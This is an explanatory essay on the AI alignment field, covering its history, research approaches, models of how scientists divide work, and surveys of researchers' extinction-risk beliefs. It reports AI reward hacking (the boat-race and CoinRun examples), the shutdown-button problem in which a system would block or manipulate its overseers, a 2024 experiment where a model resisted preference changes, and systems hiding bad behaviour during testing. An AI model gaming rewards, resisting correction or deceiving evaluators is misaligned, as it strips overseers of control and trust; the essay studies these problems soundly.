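# The AI alignment field, its high stakes and its competing approaches

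## What the alignment problem is and how a field formed around it

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals people intend. The worry behind it is about as old as the computer, but the field is much younger. A handful of people worked on the problem in the 2000s, the name dates from 2014, and the large AI companies now run alignment teams. Many of the field's founders took up the work because they thought failure could lead to human extinction.

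A common small example of the problem comes from a boat-racing video game. Researchers at OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, trained a program to steer a boat around a course. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn the most points. The program earned points by hitting targets along the track. According to the company's account, quoted on Wikipedia, it found a lagoon where the boat could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, which scored higher than completing the course normally. The software worked correctly, but the score was a poor measure of what the researchers wanted, which was for the boat to race.

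Researchers call this reward hacking. *AI Alignment*, a long survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), traces it to proxy rewards, which are easy to compute and optimise but leave out part of what people care about. The survey also describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a program learns the wrong aim even though the reward is correct. Its example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the program is supposed to collect a coin. When experimenters moved the coin, the program still played skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. A better scoring rule would fix the boat's behaviour but not this failure, because CoinRun's scoring rule was already correct.

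### The basic terms

Ji and colleagues describe alignment as the attempt to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and say it concerns what a system aims at more than what it can do. This description leaves open whose intentions should count. Burden's history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023), allows for those of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Researchers still dispute exactly what "alignment" means.

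AI safety is the wider field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, and alignment is one part of it. *Don't call it AI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes alignment from AI control, which covers efforts to keep humans able to control a system or to restrict its capabilities. The meaning of "safety" is also contested. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares how two American policy documents use the word. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights follows conventional safety science, which tries to keep the risks of a technology, including discrimination, below an acceptable threshold in normal use. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 dealt mainly with mass casualties and large financial damage, up to human extinction. Wang points out that a model could satisfy either document and fail the other. The alignment field grew mostly out of the tradition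 behind the California bill.

That tradition's central term is existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Ji and colleagues also count stagnation and "lock-in", where the world enters a bad state that nobody can undo, as existential risks.

A threat model describes how harm would come about, so that researchers know what to prevent. Ji and colleagues use a four-step model from the researcher Richard Ngo. People build AI systems far more intelligent than themselves; those systems pursue large-scale goals; the goals conflict with human intentions and values; and as a result humans lose control of their future. All four steps have to happen, so the full sequence is less likely than its least likely step, and Ji and colleagues claim only a "non-trivial" likelihood for each. Researchers who accept this model can still choose which step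 to try to prevent. One may try to give systems the right goals, while another assumes that some goals will come out wrong and looks for ways to keep such systems correctable.

Choices of that kind produce research agendas, which are lines of work held together by a shared method, aim or group of people. An agenda usually spans several papers and organisations. An approach is a family of agendas that rely on the same basic idea for making AI safe.

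### From warnings to institutions

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, raised the worry with a general audience in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He thought people should expect machines to take control at some stage, but said little about how this would happen or what anyone might do about it.

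In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener explained how a machine could do harm by pursuing a purpose its makers had not properly specified. He started from programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the people who had programmed them. Such machines acted quickly and in ways their makers had not foreseen. He argued that people might well come to understand a machine's behaviour eventually, but that this would not help them stop it if the machine had already finished its task. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns nuclear strategy from war games and wins on points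 while sacrificing national survival. If people cannot step in once a machine is running, Wiener concluded, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Neither man started a field. Wiener came to be seen as a forerunner after readers of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the later discussion took place, came across his article. One post there, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, notes its strong overlap with the forum's own themes. In the intervening years, the statistician I. J. Good described the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one and leave human intelligence far behind. Burden considers nearly all of this thinking before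 2000 extremely speculative, without the formal framework or the observations to support such large claims.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded the field's first institution, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000 to build advanced AI safely. Over the following years the institute turned from hastening such systems to studying their dangers, though Burden could not establish exactly when. Yudkowsky called the goal "Friendly AI". His best-known proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, was that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agreed. The proposal was more a design philosophy than a plan, and it did not specify how much agreement would be enough. The institute sold its name in December 2012 and a month later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

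Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, gave the argument its standard two-part form. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a more intelligent machine won't necessarily have kinder goals. Instrumental convergence holds that systems with very different goals benefit from the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Bostrom's example is a superintelligent system that is told to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and blocks anyone who tries to interfere. Asking for only a million paperclips does not help, because the system can never be quite certain of its count and has reason to spend every available resource on recounting. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these arguments together and won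 praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk.

In October of that year MIRI announced a technical paper, "Corrigibility", by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. A corrigible system, in the words of the announcement, MIRI's *New paper* (2014), cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. The paper's test case is an AI with a shutdown button, and the difficulty shows up in a few lines of mathematics. Let U1 measure how well the AI does its normal job, and U2 how cleanly it shuts down. Define a combined goal V that equals U1 as long as nobody has pressed the button and U2 once somebody has. An AI that maximises V compares the score it can expect in each case:

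- If it expects more from U1, it gains by keeping people away from the button.
- If it expects more from U2, it gains by making them press it, for example by frightening them.
- If its designers scale the two scores to be equal, it has no reason to do either, but only for a moment. The next setback at work lowers the expected U1, and shutdown becomes the better deal.

MIRI reported that no proposal met all of its requirements and called the problem "wide-open". In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a page accompanying their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that they later put the puzzle to workshops of mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and that nobody found a really good answer. How relevant the puzzle is to real systems depends on how closely they resemble maximisers of a score. Yudkowsky and Soares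 compare it to a physics exercise about a perfect sphere on a frictionless slope. They argue that the exercise is unrealistic, but that anyone who fails it will do worse on the real problem. Burden is more doubtful that real systems will resemble maximisers. He argues that humans do not obviously maximise anything, so human-level general intelligence cannot require it, though more intelligent systems may differ.

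Yudkowsky and Soares also credit the "Corrigibility" paper with introducing the term "AI alignment problem", in place of their own "friendly AI problem" and other people's "control problem". The LessWrong post *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* instead credits a November 2014 essay by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, which used the phrase "the value alignment problem". People close to MIRI remember Russell suggesting the word "alignment" to them in conversation that year, which would make both accounts roughly right. According to the same post, the term caught on only in 2018, when a widely read newsletter and then a new research site, the Alignment Forum, put it in their titles.

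By 2016 the work had reached mainstream computer science. That year, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Dario Amodei and five co-authors, restated the worry as problems that machine learning researchers could work on with existing systems, such as reward hacking. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* calls it a landmark paper. Also in 2016, Russell and colleagues opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and OpenAI's safety work accelerated. Russell is also co-author of the standard university textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*. Its third edition, in 2009, mentioned existential risk, and its fourth, in 2020, presented the alignment problem in the introductory chapter in the authors' own voice.

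AI companies later formed their own alignment teams, which gave researchers access to the largest models. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both employ alignment researchers. In 2023 OpenAI announced a programme, Superalignment, that planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use large amounts of computing power to run it on aligning still more capable systems.

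### What made it a field of its own

Much of this work could have remained a small part of machine learning. It became a separate field partly because its members agreed on a goal and on little else. Subfields usually form around a technique or a type of data, but alignment researchers shared an outcome they wanted to prevent, so a proof about utility functions, a new training method and a philosophical account of human values could all count as contributions. In its early years, MIRI even used the word "alignment" for anything that would get good results out of powerful AI, including limits on what a system could do.

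The systems that worried early alignment researchers did not exist. "Corrigibility" acknowledges this, and argues that people should understand what kind of reasoning would keep a machine open to correction before anyone builds one able to resist or deceive its programmers. The early work was therefore almost entirely theoretical, and critics could ask what would ever prove it wrong. The gap between theory and evidence has since narrowed. Yudkowsky and Soares point to a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, and they count it as a prediction come true. The experiment supports the narrow claim that a trained system can act to preserve its goals, but it cannot show that a much more capable system would do so successfully.

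Such work did not fit easily into established science. Yudkowsky and Soares recall how hard it was to get outside grantmakers and journal editors even to understand what the shutdown problem was. The field instead developed its own ways to publish and fund research. Researchers posted their arguments on LessWrong, and later on the Alignment Forum, without waiting for a journal. Funding came largely from donors who shared their concern. The foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.6 million over five years for CHAI when it started. In 2017 the investor Jaan Tallinn funded a new grants programme, and MIRI received gifts from people who had become rich through cryptocurrency. Researchers could therefore find readers and salaries without first persuading the machine learning profession, which helped unusual work survive but also meant that some of it did not get rigorous outside review.

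### The main approaches

Learning from feedback responds to the problem in the boat example, that nobody can write down a complete scoring rule. Developers instead train a model on human or AI judgements of its outputs. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. The predicted score is still a proxy, and Ji and colleagues cite evidence that more capable systems exploit a flawed proxy more.

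Feedback is also limited by how well the person giving it can judge the work. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI on tasks whose results people cannot easily check, such as writing a long proof or a large program. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, in the hope that the judge can recognize a flaw more easily when one system points it out.

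Interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers adjusted by training, not written by engineers, so its outputs may look fine while the process behind them is aimed at something else. This happened with the CoinRun program, and the problem became visible only when somebody moved the coin.

Model evaluation tests what a system can do and how it behaves, using standard sets of questions or deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. It does not make a model safer by itself, but it provides evidence for decisions such as whether to release the model.

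Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what goals, agency and optimisation are. The shutdown problem is a typical example. Defenders of this work want to know what a correctable AI would look like before anyone tries to train one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training one without this knowledge to choosing training examples for addition while knowing only a handful of sums.

Other researchers hope to design systems that are safe from the start, rather than correct finished models. CHAI's version treats a human and a machine as partners in a game where both do well when the human's preferences are satisfied, but only the human knows those preferences. The machine has a reason to let itself be switched off, because it can learn about them from the human's decision. This directly addresses the shutdown problem, but it works only as long as the machine stays uncertain about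 what the human prefers.

It is an open question why one goal led to so many methods. One answer is that high stakes increase the number of competing approaches, because people abandon fewer ideas when failure may be final. The history is consistent with that claim but does not prove it. *Superintelligence* brought the extinction argument to a wide public in the same years that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, transformed AI, and Burden credits both with attracting talent and money. More researchers, with more systems to experiment on, might have produced just as many approaches whatever they believed about extinction.

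## Why high stakes might lead to many approaches, in theory

The argument that people abandon fewer ideas when failure may be final works only if total effort can grow. When total effort is fixed, higher stakes give nobody a reason to spread it across more approaches.

### The allocation argument

Suppose a funder has a fixed number of researchers to assign, and alignment research either succeeds or fails. Call the value of success V and the chance of success P. P depends on how many researchers work on each approach, and the funder wants the assignment that maximizes V × P. Multiplying V by ten makes every assignment ten times as valuable, so the best assignment stays the same. This holds for cautious funders too, because with only two possible outcomes, everyone prefers the highest chance of the good one.

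Higher stakes justify a larger budget because they make more research groups worth funding. A funder who can hire more people should keep doing so as long as the next group adds more expected value than it costs. Research also tends to have diminishing returns, so each extra person on an approach adds less than the one before. At some point, the next group will do more good on a neglected second approach than on the favourite, which already has many people working on it.

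The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real approach. With n researchers, each of three approaches succeeds with probability c(1 − 2^(−n/10)), where c is 0.30 for approach A, 0.15 for B and 0.05 for C. An approach's chance of success can't exceed c however many people work on it, and every ten researchers added halve the remaining gap to c. Ten researchers cost 1 unit, and the funder adds ten to an approach whenever the value of success times the added probability exceeds that cost. The funder ignores the small chance that two approaches both succeed.

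If success is worth 10, the first ten people on A add 0.15 to the chance of success, which is worth 1.5. The next ten on A or the first ten on B would each add only 0.075, worth 0.75, so the funder hires only the first ten on A. If success is worth 20, each of those two other groups is worth 1.5, and the funder hires both. If success is worth 50, the first ten people on C, who add only 0.025, are worth 1.25, so the funder hires them too.

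| Value of success | People on A | People on B | People on C | Total | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 15% |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30% |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 | 40% |

A funder who has exactly thirty people should put 20 on A and 10 on B whatever success is worth.

An approach gets its first ten people once V exceeds 2/c, which is about 7 for A, 13 for B and 40 for C. An approach with a tenth of A's ceiling therefore needs stakes ten times as high. Once all three approaches are funded, higher stakes add people but not approaches. At a value of 1,000, the funder would hire 200 people and still support only three. Some of the new people could look for a fourth, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic that they would find one.

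Ignoring the chance that more than one approach succeeds makes C, the long shot, look more useful than it is. If the three approaches succeeded or failed independently, some of C's successes would come when A or B had already solved the problem, and C would need a value of a little over 60 instead of 40. C would add even less if all three tended to fail for the same reasons.

Higher stakes also don't necessarily lead to larger budgets. If success means preventing human extinction, V is so large that a funder following the rule would hire everybody who could help at all, and no real funder does. Actual budgets depend on how much money the people who accept the argument have and how many capable researchers they can find, neither of which automatically grows with the danger.

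### Models of how scientists divide their work

Philosophers of science have studied a closely related problem, the division of cognitive labour. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether scientists who each make a sensible choice might do badly as a community. In his example, a group of chemists wants the structure of one very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build toy models. Everybody agrees that crystallography gives an individual chemist the better chance, so everybody uses it, and they never find the structure because only model-building could have worked. Scientific communities have sometimes been luckier. In the 1920s and 1930s, the geologist Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on continental drift even though geophysics seemed to rule it out.

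Kitcher's formula for a method's chance of success has the same shape as the one in the illustration. With N chemists in all, ceilings p1 and p2 for the two methods, and a constant k for how quickly the methods respond to extra people, the best number to put on the first method is

n = (kN + ln p1 − ln p2) / 2k

The formula does not include the molecule's importance. With the illustration's numbers (N = 30, p1 = 0.30, p2 = 0.15 and k = 0.069), n is 20, the same split as before. Under the formula, dividing the community is better only if ln p1 − ln p2 is smaller than kN, which in the illustration means a workforce of more than ten. Kitcher took N as given in deriving the formula. At the end of the article he conceded that this was unreasonable, since a society also decides how many scientists each field gets, and the stakes would affect that decision.

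He also considered methods that need a critical mass, where returns grow slowly at first, then speed up and level off. Suppose each of two methods needs 100 people to reach its full potential. In a field of 100 or fewer, it is best for everyone to work on the better method. With more than 200, both methods can reach their full potential, so both deserve support. Between those sizes, whether to support both depends on how far apart their prospects are. If research works like this, the number of approaches could stay the same for years as the budget grows, then rise quickly.

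Most sciences have no central planner, and Kitcher suggested that ambition could partly replace one. If whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, each chemist's chance falls as a method gets more crowded. Some will therefore move to the less promising method to improve their own odds. In the illustration, thirty chemists seeking the prize would settle with 27 on A and 3 on B. Their joint chance of success would be about 28%, compared with 26% if everybody chose A and 30% for the best split. A bigger prize would not change how the thirty divide, though it might bring more people into the field.

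Altruism could also spread researchers across approaches. Kitcher described scientists who pursue an idea they consider inferior because the community needs somebody to pursue it, but he expected real people to be only imperfectly altruistic. A field whose members joined to prevent a disaster might contain more such scientists than most fields do. High stakes could therefore increase variety in a second way, even with a fixed budget. They would leave the best division of researchers among approaches unchanged but might bring the actual division closer to it.

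Michael Strevens developed the argument about ambition in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, however close the others were. Strevens explained the rule as a way to divide resources among research programmes for the greatest benefit to society. He compared it with a scheme that rewards scientists according to how much they add to their project's chance of success. The priority rule draws more people to the most promising project than that scheme does, but it leaves some reason to try the others. He argued that the resulting division of resources is close to the best one.

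In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) objected that Kitcher's and Strevens's models unrealistically assume scientists know how many colleagues work on each project and how its chance of success depends on that number. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier project and a harder one that needed more people. When all the scientists could see what everyone else was doing, most correctly chose the harder project. When they could see only half as far, most chose the easier one, and when they could see even less, none chose the harder one. Scientists also made mistakes when they held differing beliefs about how hard the projects were, with up to about 12% choosing the wrong one. In a community of only 50, scientists erred towards the harder project instead, so the model gives no single prediction for the alignment field, which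 began with a handful of people.

They also doubted that the probabilities in these models mean what Kitcher and Strevens need them to mean. A project either rests on sound assumptions or it doesn't, so its "chance of success" can only be somebody's judgement, and scientists have little basis for agreeing on that judgement when all the concepts are new. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objected that Strevens's argument assumes credited findings will replicate, even though the priority rule discourages anyone from checking, because whoever comes second gets little or no credit.

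The models so far describe a race to one known goal. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) instead modelled scientists exploring a topic without knowing where its important results lie. They represented the topic as a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square is one way of studying the topic, and its height shows how important the results would be. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills. "Followers" move towards successful squares that others have already visited, while "mavericks" look for squares nobody has tried. A community of 400 followers explored 17% of the important squares in 1,000 rounds, while 400 mavericks explored 90% in 200 rounds. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share explored from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon attribute this partly to mavericks helping followers out of dead ends.

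Much of this result came from programming errors. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015), Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson inspected the original code and found that the control scientists, who should have walked steadily across flat ground, stood still 98% of the time. Isolated followers could get stuck going back and forth between two squares. After the errors were fixed, 100 control scientists found both hills in a median of 41 rounds, compared with 54 for 100 mavericks. The gain in mixed groups came entirely from the mavericks' own exploring. On more rugged landscapes, learning from others sometimes made no difference, and whether it helped depended on features that scientists may be unable to know. Alexander and his co-authors accepted that diversity can be good for science, but they did not think this model had shown it.

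Other landscape models have given mixed results. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributed the original findings to implausible modelling choices and built an alternative in which a mix of explorers and followers helped, within limits. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reports that the original program's results can be reproduced in another programming language, but that small changes to the scientists' rules matter a great deal. In a later simulation, *Better than Best*, groups whose members picked at random among the better solutions they knew of could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one.

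A group whose members always copy the best known solution can settle too early. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) examines this danger, with peptic ulcer research as its historical case. Doctors suspected in the nineteenth century that bacteria caused ulcers, largely gave up the idea in the mid-twentieth, and returned to it after Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published their evidence in the early 1980s. In Zollman's model, scientists repeatedly choose between methods, see their own and their colleagues' results, and then use whichever method looks better. An unlucky run can make the better method look worse. If everybody hears about it at once, everybody may drop the method, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake.

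A community is safer if some of its members keep pursuing a method for a while after discouraging results, either because they haven't heard about those results or because they started with strong convictions. But this diversity must eventually end for the community to settle on the better method. Zollman warns, in a passage reproduced on Concept Cartography's online reference page *transient diversity*, that limited information and strong convictions "together make the diversity too stable", which leads to worse results than either does alone.

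Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that the benefit of limiting communication disappears under other settings of the model. According to the summary in the blog post *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020), they concluded that the benefit arises only for hard problems, where scientists struggle to tell the options apart. Alignment may well be that hard, but the model can't show whether it is. The general benefit of temporary variety has held up better than any particular way of producing it, but *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) points out that the mechanisms that maintain variety can also delay agreement on a theory that works.

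*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) applies this literature to AI and distinguishes two benefits of variety. A varied community considers more hypotheses, and it keeps exploring for longer. Neither benefit depends on the stakes, so the models support pursuing more than one idea about a molecule or an ulcer as much as about human extinction. They support the claim that a larger workforce should spread out across approaches, but they don't test whether fear of extinction produces a larger workforce.

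### Other explanations and what they predict

If high stakes lead to more approaches by increasing the field's budget, new approaches should appear as money and people arrive. The least promising should be added last and dropped first when money runs short. Funders who fear extinction would spread a given sum no more widely than funders who don't. Several other explanations for the field's many approaches make different predictions.

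Alignment may simply be pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on basic concepts, methods and tests of success. The idea comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn called the shared achievements and standards of a mature science its paradigm, and argued that they let scientists concentrate on detailed puzzles. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools coexist and each has to defend its own foundations, as happened in the study of light before Newton. Without an agreed test, nobody can show conclusively that a school has failed, so old approaches survive as new ones appear.

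Alignment is particularly hard to test. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that mainstream AI research has to show what a system can do, whereas alignment research has to show what it will not do, even in conditions nobody has tried. A capable system might also hide bad behaviour during testing. The problem is easier for the chemists in Kitcher's model, which assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer.

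In a pilot for a larger study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. One person did the coding, and with so few papers, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. The result fits a field that rarely rules approaches out. It is weaker evidence that the field lacks agreed standards, because researchers can agree on a standard and still not check one another's work.

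If this explanation is right, alignment should have had many approaches when the field was tiny and had little funding, and other young fields should be just as divided even when little depends on them. The number of approaches should fall once researchers agree on a test, even if the stakes stay high.

Researchers may also have different threat models, so one might work on interpretability and another on scalable oversight, and both could be right about what their own problem needs. If this explains the variety of approaches, they should group by threat model, and new threat models should lead to new methods. If people who share a threat model still disagree widely about methods, their disagreement must have another cause. Researchers with different threat models may also come into conflict, because a method that reduces one danger can make another worse.

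The tastes of funders and founders could matter as much as any of this. *Some remark on the division of cognitive labor*, which is about science in general, argues that research policy affects how scientists divide their work. It adds that switching methods always takes some effort, so much depends on whom a field recruits and how it trains them. AI alignment began with a few institutions and a small circle of donors, so the people who trained its first researchers could have shaped those researchers' work for years.

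Kitcher thought such influence could be useful, because a laboratory director who moves a whole group to a neglected method can give it the critical mass that one researcher switching alone could not. In Zollman's model, rapid communication can push a community towards early agreement, so strong-minded founders might also explain how variety survived among people who read the same forums. If taste is the main cause, approaches should come and go with particular people and grants. A change of funder should alter the mix even when nobody's view of the danger or the evidence has changed.

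The explanations can also combine. A donor may give out of fear of extinction and then choose where the money goes according to taste. Money from any other source, including commercial interest in AI, would have the same diminishing returns. Separating the effect of stakes from the effect of size would require comparing fields, or groups within a field, that have similar resources but different beliefs about how bad failure would be.

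### Short deadlines and competition

People who believe the stakes are high often also believe that time is short, and a short deadline favours fewer approaches. In the illustration, the funder supports all three approaches when success is worth 50. Suppose A works on today's models while B and C need years of groundwork, and the deadline cuts B's ceiling from 0.15 to 0.03 and C's from 0.05 to 0.01. The first ten people on B now add 0.015, which is worth 0.75, and the first ten on C are worth only 0.25. The funder keeps thirty people on A and drops B and C, even though success is still worth 50.

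Kitcher derived a related result for two rival theories, one of which is slightly more likely to be true. Call the two probabilities q1 and q2. If everyone works on the likelier theory, the community gains u1 if it is true and loses u1 if it is false. If the community divides, it has a probability p of settling the question correctly, and that outcome is worth u2, which is less than u1. Dividing is better when

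p × u2 > (q1 − q2) × u1

With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and p at 0.5, the community should divide if u2 is more than 40% of u1. Higher stakes don't change this if they multiply u1 and u2 equally. But a deadline can make acting at once more valuable, which raises u1 relative to u2 and can make backing the favourite the better choice.

Muldoon and Weisberg found that scientists with a limited view of their field crowd onto the easier project, and they argued that competing for priority would make the crowding worse. In alignment, the easier project would usually be one that researchers can try on existing models and publish within months, such as a refinement of learning from feedback. Companies racing to release products have another reason to prefer this work, since it often makes their products more useful. The choice is then hard to reverse, because someone who has spent years training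 models cannot quickly become a specialist in agent foundations.

A funder who expects a large danger in the distant future has reason to support more approaches as money comes in, while one who expects the same danger soon may support fewer. If budgets and urgency rise together, the number of approaches could grow even as most researchers come to work on a few of them.

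## What draws researchers in, according to field studies and surveys

Fear of extinction can enlarge the alignment field only if people act on it by changing jobs or giving money. The usual argument for doing this comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where a given amount of effort does the most good.

### From an argument to a career

The case for joining the field combines the scale of the harm, how much other people neglect it, and the chance that one more person would help. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each doubling of the number of alignment researchers lowers the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, each doubling then saves eight million lives on average. In a field of 1,000 researchers, one newcomer adds about one seven-hundredth of a doubling, which saves roughly 11,500 lives. In a field of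 100,000, the same newcomer would save about 115. Longtermists, who give great weight to people not yet born, would put both figures far higher.

The weak point of this estimate is the tenth of a percentage point, which nobody can measure. If the true figure is a thousand times smaller, the newcomer to the small field would save about 12 lives, and an ordinary career with regular donations to a good charity might do better. The effect could be negative if the research makes AI products more useful and so speeds up the development of dangerous systems.

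Recruits who accept this reasoning should also look for neglected approaches within the field. Those who did would resemble Kitcher's altruistic scientists.

The reasoning also favours recruitment. The LessWrong post *now what why field builders need more skin in the game* describes a popular version, in which someone who recruits two people like themselves doubles their impact, even if they give up research altogether. But the post points out that if everyone recruited, nobody would be left to do the research.

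Researchers' own accounts suggest that concern about existential risk drew some of them to the field. In December 2025, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported that many of the most prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings on the subject, along with his Harry Potter fan fiction, with shaping their decision to join. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which are summarised in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech news site SMARTmania. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and said he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish, by contrast, left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government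 oversight.

Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. People also tend to explain old decisions by their present beliefs. Few would volunteer that they came for the salary, though Transformer notes that the average computer science PhD student earns about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

### How the community brings people in

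In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues looked at recruitment from the outside, asking what social, intellectual and organisational practices build and sustain the AI safety community. They argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one community with an epistemic culture, a shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge. They deliberately leave out researchers who work mainly on AI's present harms.

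Ahmed and colleagues' article opens with an imaginary student who wants to use computer science ethically. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI and decides to make a career of reducing its risks. The student then takes a job building large language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Ahmed and colleagues consider this story close to what some real people do.

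Ahmed and colleagues qualitatively analyzed four places where the community does its work: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Each can support the others. Forums and advisers bring in newcomers and suggest what they might work on. Forecasts estimate when the danger might arrive and how likely it is, papers turn it into research problems, and prizes pay people to work on questions the community considers important. People who join out of moral concern therefore learn to judge evidence among others who share that concern, and their forecasts and papers give new readers a reason to be concerned too. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and that the culture fuses moral convictions with claims about the world.

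Researchers who care about what they study can still be right about it, as cancer researchers can. But mixing that concern with research is a bigger problem in a field where outside checks are rare, as Navaie's small pilot suggests they are in alignment.

A study of this kind can show how a book's ideas might lead a reader to a job in the field, but not how many people took that route or how many would have joined anyway. Ahmed and colleagues chose sites inside the community, so researchers who came to alignment from computer security and never read the forums would hardly appear. They also have no comparison group of students who read the same books but went into other careers. Wang cites the study in describing this culture as a force behind much current research and policymaking, but an analysis of four sites can't support so large a claim.

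Money also complicates the question of what draws researchers in. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which spent part of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, made large grants to the community. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues found that the community was still strong afterwards. The community evidently did not depend on that one donor, though other donors with similar beliefs remained.

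Following applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a place on a training programme would give better evidence about cause, since the two groups should start out with similar beliefs. The same group has a second project, on the working practices of alignment researchers, according to the seminar page of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. That project could show what recruits do once they join the field, but it would have the same difficulty establishing cause.

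### What AI researchers believe about extinction

Surveys of AI researchers in general can show how far belief in extinction risk extends beyond this community. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop. It published the fourth round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the main results.

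Two other surveys took different approaches. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers who had published AI papers an open question (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Field looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreement about existential risk (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

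| Survey | People invited | Answers analysed | Reported response rate | Main question about danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 19,874 | 1,580 | 10% | How likely is AI to cause extinction or something comparable? |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 4,260 | 7.6% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Field | 1,090 | 111 | 10% | How far do you agree with each of nine statements? |

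The response rates are low. Of the people O'Donovan's team invited, 7.6% started the questionnaire and only 5.3% finished it.

AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the wording that O'Donovan and colleagues quote from the 2023 round. In the new round, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%, because some people gave much higher numbers. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The question also covers futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses power, so the answers are not estimates of extinction alone.

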